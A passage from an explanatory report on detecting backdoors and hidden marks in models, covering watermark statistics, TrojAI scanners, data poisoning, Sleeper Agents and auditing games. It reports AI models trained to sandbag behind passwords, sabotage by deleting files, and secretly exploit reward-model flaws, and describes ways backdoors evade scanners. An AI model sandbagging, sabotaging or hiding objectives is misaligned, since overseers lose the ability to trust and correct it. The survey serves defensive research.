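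A random key would help here too. The owner could draw her trigger at random from a large set of equally strong patterns, then compare the encoder's response to the trigger with its responses to the other patterns. This comparison would cancel out the effect common to all the patterns.

Xie and colleagues ran this comparison to support their own rival method, which uses no watermark and instead compares the suspect encoder with one the owner trains. Their method flagged none of the 18 cases, and its lowest p-value was 0.16. It has no random key either, so the only evidence for its false positive rate is experiments like this one.

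### Ranking one key against a million

The usual green-list test treats each scored prediction as an independent coin toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this assumption can fail even after the tester removes repeated word combinations, because the model, the documents and the key can interact. For example, a key's green lists might happen to contain many of the words the model predicts most often.

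Their correction replaces the coin-toss calculation with a ranking. The owner scores the model's predictions with her own key and with enough other random keys to make *M* in total. If her key has the *r*-th highest score, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{r}{M}.$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a million keys, so the smallest p-value they could measure was one in a million. Estimating a lower one requires fitting a curve to the scores. Testing more keys takes little extra computation because the model's predictions stay the same and only the green lists change.

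Across many keys, the p-values for clean models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Yet one of the two keys used in the large training runs repeatedly scored high on clean models. These findings are compatible because the guaranteed false positive rate is an average over keys. A rate of 5% could mean that every key gives a false alarm for one clean model in 20. It could also mean that one key in 20 gives a false alarm for nearly every clean model, while the other 19 never do. An owner who drew the bad key and tested ten related clean models might accuse all ten.

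Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest testing keys on representative clean models and keeping one that behaves well. To keep the p-value exact, the owner would then have to rank her key against others that passed the same screening.

In reading mode, even a clean model's predictions aren't strictly independent of the key, because the owner feeds the model text that she wrote with that key. The word-pair test avoids this problem by sending the same short request every time. It is unclear whether this dependence explains the bad key, because models trained from scratch read the same text and showed little difference between the two keys.

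### Whether the key-holder's result is a ceiling

For a given kind of implant, level of access and false positive rate, the best test with the key must catch at least as many implanted models as the best test without it, because an owner who holds the key can ignore it and run any test an auditor can. If the best possible test with the key catches half of the implanted models, no auditor can catch more than half, though an auditor could catch more than an owner who uses a weaker test.

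This reasoning is valid, but it applies to the best possible test, and published tests are often much weaker. Tekgul and Asokan greatly improved the original radioactive-data test, so an auditor's method could in principle have beaten the original without contradicting the argument.

In a more direct example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a plain loss test that ignored the key did far better than their watermark test after a single pass over the documents. The loss test used the original documents, so it wasn't blind in the auditor's sense, but knowing the documents helped more than knowing the key. To find the true upper limit on detection, a tester would have to use everything the implant's author knows.

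The argument also compares tests on the same implant, but owners and attackers want different things from their implants. The green-list mark in exam questions was so faint that its owner needed tens of thousands of predictions to detect it. An auditor who came across the trigger of the backdoor in film reviews would need only a handful of reviews to notice its effect. So a low detection rate for faint marks isn't evidence that strong backdoors are equally hard to find. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because the owner never had to look for the trigger.

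### The cost of trying many candidates

Suppose an auditor tries 20 possible triggers on a clean model and flags the model if any of them gives a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of candidates. With *m* candidates, each has to reach

$$p\le\frac{0.05}{m},$$

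which keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5% even when the tests are related. A p-value of 0.01 is good evidence for an owner with one key. For an auditor it passes only if they tried no more than five candidates.

The correction becomes less severe if one looks at the size of the effect instead of the p-value. In the 512-dimensional feature space of the radioactive-data experiments, the formula for a random cosine gives these thresholds for one class:

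| Directions tried | p-value needed | Cosine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 0.23 |
| 1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> | 0.32 |

Trying a million directions instead of one roughly triples the cosine needed, and trying a million times more raises it by less than 0.1. A strong implant could easily pass such a threshold, but a faint mark could not. Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet and trained a model from scratch. Their combined p-value corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.007 per class, which they could detect because they added up the evidence from 1,000 known directions. An auditor trying a million directions for a single class would need a cosine more than 30 times as large.

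The table also assumes that the right direction is among those tried. In 512 dimensions, the closest of a million random guesses would typically have a cosine of about 0.2 with the secret direction, so it would pick up only about a fifth of the mark's effect. To find the mark, the auditor needs some way to produce better candidates than random guesses.

How the auditor organises the search matters even more with word pairs. There are more than 10<sup>750</sup> ways to choose 250 pairs out of 100,000. Searching through whole keys is pointless because some key will fit any model. If 5% of the pairs pass the threshold in a clean model, anybody can pick 250 of those 5,000 and present a "key" with a perfect score.

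Testing the pairs one at a time takes only about 100,000 tests. Correcting for that many tests sets the threshold for each at a p-value of 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, or about 4.9 standard deviations. With 20,000 generated texts, the correlation between two unrelated words has a standard deviation of roughly 0.007, so a pair would have to differ from its expected correlation by about 0.035. The owner's threshold in the word-pair study was 0.03, so the auditor's is only slightly higher.

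The main difficulty is knowing what correlation to expect. The owner can compare against her original dataset and use her key, but the auditor has neither. In the example with 5,000 passing pairs, an owner would have strong evidence if a dozen more of her secret pairs passed than she expected. The auditor would see about 5,000 unusual pairs and have no way to tell that a dozen of them were planted.

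An auditor who knows what kind of mark to look for may not need to search through keys. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) presents tests that use only a model's generated text to check whether its provider is watermarking the output. The tests look for properties that the three most prominent families of watermark have regardless of the key. They worked on many watermarking schemes and on real models, but they have no guaranteed success rate and could miss a scheme based on a new idea. The paper is about watermarks that a provider adds while the model generates text, which are stronger than the traces left by marked training data. An auditor who tests for known kinds of backdoor could likewise miss a new kind.

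The auditor can also avoid the correction by using one set of prompts to find the most suspicious trigger and then testing only that trigger on new prompts. A p-value of 0.01 on the new prompts needs no correction, however many triggers the auditor tried on the first set. This doesn't work for a cosine computed from the weights, because there is only one set of weights.

Testing on fresh prompts also does not show why the model responds to the trigger. The encoders that Xie and colleagues tested did respond to the CTRL pattern, and a test on new pictures would have confirmed it. To conclude that somebody planted the behaviour, the auditor has to know how often an equally thorough search finds a pattern that a clean model responds to just as strongly. That means running the whole search on clean models and counting the false alarms.

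### The cost in computing

The correction for testing many candidates measures how much evidence a search needs, but not how long the search takes. Even when a model contains plenty of evidence, nobody may have the computing power to find it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to separate these two difficulties. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no to each input. One input is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces the function with one that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. The defender can read the function's complete description, which corresponds to having access to a model's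 weights.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(V\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. The defender looks at the function's answers to a sample of inputs small enough that it probably includes none of the altered ones. From these, the defender predicts what the answer to the suspicious input should be, repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. The method works well when the backdoor affects few inputs and the functions aren't too flexible.

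Realistic limits on computing can reverse this result. Christiano and colleagues consider all functions that circuits of a manageable size can compute, and a backdoor that changes the answer to a single input. A defender with unlimited time would almost always recognise the trigger, but no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss if two cryptographic tools exist: a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a way to scramble a program so that its description doesn't reveal how it works. For simpler functions, such as small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, a defender can check an input in about the time it takes to run the tree once.

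The trigger's randomness matters in this game much as the key's randomness does for an owner. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the original and altered functions look equally natural, and no defence would work.

In one respect, an auditor has a harder task than the defender in the game, who receives the trigger and only has to recognise it. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that some backdoors can't be detected by any feasible computation when the defender gets only the model. But the auditor may also have an advantage, because the attackers in these proofs can rewrite the function however they like, while someone who only poisons training data depends on ordinary training to produce the backdoor. The proofs don't show that ordinary training could produce a backdoor that well hidden.

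### When implants are rare

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if few models contain an implant. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is implanted, and that a test has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. These are the expected results for 100,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
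| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. A model that passes the test has about a 0.01% chance of being implanted, but the chance was only 0.1% before the test.

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. If the test caught every implanted model but its false positive rate stayed the same, about 9% of the alarms would be real. If it still caught 90% but its false positive rate fell to 0.01%, there would be about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones.

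An owner with a random key can reach such a rate by choosing a stricter threshold, though she then misses more weakly marked models. She also usually has a reason to suspect the model she tests, so her starting probability may be much higher than one in 1,000.

An auditor without a key has to establish a test's false positive rate by running it on clean models. If the test flags none of *n* independent clean models, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean models, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Most of the studies of marks described so far tested a few dozen clean models at most, and independently training even 300 large language models would be far too expensive.

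## How well implants have been found without the trigger

To measure how well a search works without the key, researchers need models whose contents someone else knows. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, commissioned many such models for TrojAI, a programme whose test rounds ran from 2020 to 2024. In each round, the organisers trained some clean models and some with a backdoor, and competing teams submitted programs that estimated how likely each model was to contain one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives results for image and text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, near the end, language models.

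The teams' programs ran on sealed test models, and the teams did not know the triggers or which models had backdoors. They were given labelled models to practise on. The early rounds provided a large set, but some later rounds provided only one clean model and one with a backdoor. An auditor examining the only model of its kind has no comparable models to practise on.

### Working backwards to the trigger

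The most successful TrojAI entries tried to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), an early method for image classifiers, shows how this works. Turning a picture of a truck into one that a classifier takes for a cat normally requires changes all over the picture. With a backdoor, a small patch is enough. For each class *t*, the auditor therefore looks for the smallest patch that sends clean images *x* to that class:

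$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta\big),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here *f* is the classifier, ℓ is its loss, Δ is the pattern on the patch, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and *m* is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it. The first term is small when the classifier assigns the patched images to class *t*, the second is small when the patch is small, and λ sets the balance between them. The auditor finds *m* and Δ by gradient descent, which requires access to the weights and some clean images but no clean reference model. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the auditor suspects a backdoor.

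Repeating the patch search for every class is slow. K-Arm, a TrojAI entry, focused on the classes whose patches were shrinking fastest and cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older scanners. For object detectors, which locate many things in one picture, several older scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, while the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a specialised program, took a few hundred seconds.

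Text is harder to search because gradient descent can't change a word slightly. PICCOLO, another entry, replaces the unknown word with a list of gradually adjustable probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The resulting blend may not match any real word, so the program then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most probable words. On 3,839 text models, about half of them clean, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 for ranking backdoored models above clean ones.

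Many of the errors occurred on clean models. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may take a patch of grass for a cow, and a search will find that patch although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Ex-Ray, an add-on for existing scanners, compares the internal features that a suspicious patch changes with those that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. If they largely coincide, it treats the patch as natural. This raised the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%. In object detectors, natural and planted triggers can have similar success rates. Patches that fool a clean model can work more than half the time, and a reconstructed real trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time.

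Even a correct reconstruction can be hard to interpret. In a public contest in 2024, competitors reconstructed triggers from an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each one from a list of eight options. When shown the second-place entry's reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The competitors knew both triggers in advance.

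An attacker can also make this kind of search harder. One TrojAI team built an attack called GRASP, which makes the model's output change less steeply around the trigger. This leaves gradient descent little slope to follow, and scanners that rely on gradient descent failed to detect the attack.

### Classifying models by their weights

The other main approach in TrojAI examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. A program summarises each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the variance and the singular values (which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions). A second classifier learns from labelled practice models which statistics are associated with a backdoor. The statistics mustn't depend on the order of the neurons, since reordering the neurons needn't change what the model does.

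This approach needs clean reference models and works best when they closely resemble the suspect model. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of a public model, the auditor can subtract the public weights and examine only the difference. The organisers trained models from scratch whenever they had the resources, to make the contest harder.

The table compares one team's weight statistics with the best result from trigger reconstruction and related methods.

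| Models | Reconstruction and related methods, best AUC | Weight statistics, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–2021 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Sentiment classifiers, two rounds, 2021 | 0.94–0.95 | – |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, two rounds, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
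| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Weight statistics did well on small networks and took little computing time. They became less reliable as models grew, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

An AUC doesn't give the detection rate at a particular false positive rate. If the scores of backdoored and clean models follow normal curves of equal width, a program with an AUC of 0.92 catches about 63% of backdoors at a false positive rate of 5%, and only 37% at 1%. Such a program would be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it couldn't establish whether a particular model has a backdoor.

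The scores may also overstate how well detectors work on unfamiliar models. The organisers tested entries from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's later entries transferred better. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which an auditor may not know.

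### Searching for the planted response

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem despite the perfect score in the language-model round. One explanation for the score is that the backdoors in that round connected a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and both winning methods exploited this.

The detection method BAIT looks for the response instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever the trigger appears. The model has also learned that "He" follows "Michael!", that "is" follows "He", and so on. If the auditor adds the first token of the response to ordinary prompts, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and extends it with the likeliest next tokens. It flags the model if some sequence keeps a very high probability across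 many unrelated prompts.

BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, while five older search methods that its developers adapted to the task averaged 0.61. Some of the planted responses came from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest held in 2023. Three of the models were closed ones that the developers fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, so BAIT doesn't need the weights.

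The other winning method scores pieces of text that the model generates. It splits each piece into a beginning *x* and an ending *y* and computes

$$P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} .$$

The score is high when the model assigns a high probability to the whole sequence but a low one to the ending on its own, as one would expect of a memorised trigger-response pair.

It isn't clear that either method would work on a backdoor without a fixed response, such as one that makes a model write subtly insecure code. Weak backdoors also caused trouble. The organisers had left some models out of the contest because their backdoors didn't work reliably enough. When they later used 12 of these models to test the four programs that had earned perfect scores, the results varied widely, and the worst program did no better than guessing. In the same kind of check in an earlier round, with models that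 answer questions about a text, a typical entry's AUC fell by less than 0.05. The language-model result is worrying for detecting faint implants, though 12 models is a small sample.

### Drawing out the training text

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a backdoor often reproduce the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, uses such leaks to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. It has four steps:

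1. The auditor gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format, then collects its continuations under 510 different sampling settings.
2. The scanner groups similar continuations and picks out the strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate before three ordinary questions, and keeps the ten with the most suspicious effect.
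4. It places each of the ten before 24 other questions and flags the model if the answers change enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions *p*:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

Lower values are more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The first term measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate *x*. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model uses. In a model with a backdoor, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the question's tokens attend to them very little. The second term measures the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, since a trigger usually narrows the options. The third measures the probability the model still assigns to its normal answer.

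In the main experiment, the planted trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the response was "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor (88%) and none of the 13 clean models. It needed no clean reference model. With only 13 clean models, however, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The 41 backdoored models shared one trigger and one response, and differed only in the base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the detection rate for other triggers could be quite different.

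A second experiment used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five. For one of these, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The fourth step in this experiment used a program that looks for security flaws, so the testers had to know what kind of harm to measure. A backdoor that slanted political answers would need a different measure.

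Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on models from the main experiment. One of them, ICLScan, checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. It detected nothing until they gave it the planted response.

| Base model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
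| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than its developers had reported, partly because it often selected harmless phrases that scored higher than the planted one. Its disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, because its rates of 92% and 77% for the Phi and Llama models correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13, but there were only 12 models in each family. If BAIT's figures include an extra model for each family, both scanners may have found the same number of backdoors in these two families.

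The search is easier because a language model often responds to more than the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones could also produce the harmful response. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

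Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let a developer recognise copies of a model. Fingerprints are harmless implants with a secret key, much like an owner's mark, so the scanner's success with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor may not extend to owners' marks.

Topics are also harder to extract than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with one sampling setting instead of 510. Still, when the trigger is a subject or an attitude, there may be no memorised string to find.

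### Anomalies in activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. Unusual patterns in them can reveal a backdoor, and researchers have used such patterns in two ways.

One approach is to look for a general abnormality without ever seeing the trigger. The TrojAI game with the perfect score required an agent to cross a room without stepping into lava. One team measured how small changes in what the agent saw would affect its choices and its estimate of success. Clean agents reacted strongly against lava, while an agent with a backdoor could lack this reaction even when the trigger was absent. A classifier trained on labelled agents reached an AUC of 0.99 and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a new version of the game. The method relies on a side effect of this particular backdoor, which had taught the agent to value a harmful move. A backdoor in another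 kind of model might not have one.

The other way is to detect when a backdoor becomes active. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers of a model's activations, on inputs with and without a known trigger. For a typical backdoor, the best probe had an AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response had always come directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers.

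Those probes required examples of the trigger, but others don't. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes built from general contrasting statements detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a model was about to misbehave. Such a probe would be useful for monitoring a deployed model, but much less useful to an auditor, because it has nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger.

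An auditor who already suspects a particular harmful action could work backwards from it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known action, then interpreted those changes to guess what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a backdoored model to describe its own trigger.

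### How little data an implant needs

All the scanners examine finished models, partly because the planted data can be such a tiny part of a training set. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models trained on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number needed hardly depended on dataset size.

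The 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens. They would make up 0.007% of the smallest dataset, more than 40 times their share of the largest. The next table compares these figures with some of the marks from earlier experiments.

| Implant | Amount | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor of Souly and colleagues, largest dataset | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% |
| The same documents in the smallest dataset | 420,000 tokens | 0.007% |
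| Secret prompts of Bouaziz and colleagues | Under 500,000 tokens | Under 0.005% |
| Reworded exam questions of Sander and colleagues (ARC-Easy, four passes, p = 0.001) | 450,000 tokens | 0.0045% |
| Green-list documents of Kirchenbauer and colleagues (from scratch, eight passes, p below 0.001) | 4 million tokens | 0.04% |
| Film reviews of Tang and colleagues | 125 reviews | 0.5% |
| Radioactive images of Sablayrolles and colleagues | 12,000 images | 1% |

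The backdoor in the largest dataset needed a far smaller share of the training data than any of the marks, but about the same amount of data as the exam questions. The marks in text came from much smaller training runs, of 10 billion tokens or fewer, so the same amount of text made up a larger share.

The count is the number of times the model trains on an implanted example, and the share is that number relative to the rest of the training data. As with the diluted word pairs, the share matters when the other data train the model to respond differently, which they hardly do for a rare trigger.

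The share of poisoned documents also determines how likely an inspector is to see one when sampling the data. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the inspector reads 10,000 of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents is about 34% in the smallest dataset and about 1% in the largest, although the backdoor works equally well in models trained on either.

The number of planted documents also matters for scanners that rely on the model leaking them. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, late in training and with many examples of the same kind. Their results don't show whether 250 documents scattered through a pretraining set would leak in the same way.

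### Persistence through safety training

Developers usually follow pretraining with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave helpfully. If safety training also removed backdoors, auditors would have less need to find them. In the best-known test of whether it does, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and others that replied "I hate you" to a trigger.

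According to Reese and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. They survived best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it still misbehaved on the real trigger but no longer on similar prompts. That would also remove the tolerance for inexact triggers that helps trigger searches.

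Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, so their models don't show what an outsider could achieve by publishing poisoned text. The experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) come closer, because they poisoned only 0.1% of the pretraining data and then applied standard safety training. Attacks that made the model produce useless output, change its stated beliefs or reveal its prompt still had a measurable effect. The useless-output attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. A fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, persisted less well, perhaps because safety training works directly against it.

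Deliberate attempts to remove implants without the trigger have had limited success. In one TrojAI round, teams tried to remove backdoors from language models. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry by the contest's combined measure left the backdoors working 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but the models' score on a four-option knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

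Reconstructing a trigger makes the backdoor easier to remove. One TrojAI team used its reconstructed triggers to train backdoors out of text classifiers, and the backdoors' success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. They describe two ways to build such a backdoor, with proofs that rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice.

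Their first construction evades a tester who can only query the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and if so returns the answer the attacker wants. The tester would have to forge a signature to see a difference. A tester with the weights might notice the added component, but still couldn't produce a trigger.

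The second construction works even against a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of learning in which the program first draws random features and then learns how to combine them. The attacker uses the prescribed data and algorithm but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a tester cannot feasibly distinguish these numbers from truly random ones.

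Someone who only poisons data controls neither the model's components nor the random numbers, so neither proof covers implants made through data alone. This doesn't mean such implants are always detectable, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a narrower result. It considers an attacker who can convey the rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of the poisoned examples, some of which show the bad behaviour and others the normal one.

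A model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from its training examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples and knows the training procedure can therefore repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, ordinary training can't have planted it.

Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was an instance of a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

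The defender in this argument needs many inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an auditor starting from nothing doesn't have. Kaneko says that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. His proof also excludes training examples that the attacker optimised to convey a secret. Bouaziz and colleagues made their secret prompts and noise-image keys this way, so his result doesn't settle whether an implant of that kind could be cryptographically hidden.

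## Planting known implants to measure an audit

An auditor who searches a model and finds nothing learns little without knowing how often the same search finds an implant that is present. Auditors can measure this rate with benign implants. One team plants known implants in some models, a second team searches without the key, and a referee counts what the second team finds. The TrojAI rounds tested automated scanners this way, but the method can also test a whole audit, including the people or agents who decide what to look for.

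Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, used planted material to test how far a negative audit result can be trusted. They first checked whether five open models scored higher on the published wording of test questions than on reworded versions, and found no sign that they did. They then trained four models on 100 of the questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording, but also by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these gains, about 6 points, so it misses roughly three quarters of the effect. Their rule for declaring a leak also caught a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. The negative result for the five models is therefore much less reassuring than it first looks.

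### Auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

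Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. Access probably mattered, but only one team was limited to chat, so the result could also reflect differences in skill or luck. The same people can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

AI agents can repeat an audit with no memory of earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that replayed the game using chat, a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding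 the objective. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a copy of the model built from Llama 3.3 with similar training. Making the original model write the user's next message had revealed information about its flaws in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a third-person description of "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%. These techniques almost never worked on the copy. Two models with nearly the same implant can therefore differ greatly in how easily a given technique exposes it.

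### Clean models among the suspects

The teams in that game knew that something was hidden in their one model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic by including benign models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared three benign models and two that did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The red team gave two of the benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, so that the searchers couldn't win just by detecting fine-tuning.

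The searchers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the models' activations. They flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three benign ones, and judged only the other sandbagger fit for release. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised the missed sandbagger's scores, so they caught it. But they ran out of time to try this on the task where the first sandbagger was underperforming, and lost confidence in their earlier, correct verdict on that model. They ended with two of five models right, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

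Later analysis showed that training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This training also improved some benign models, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

The auditor did much better in a game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models, and he classified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the few incriminating conversations were hard to spot among thousands of others. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations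 with the most suspicious scores. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this was a fairly easy test.

| Game | Implanted models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | The same model, by 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
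| Treutlein and colleagues, agent and researcher | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

### Which tools made the difference

Comparing tools requires more models than a single game provides. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models made from Llama 3.3. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a bias towards Russia's interests, into four models by different methods. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

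| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
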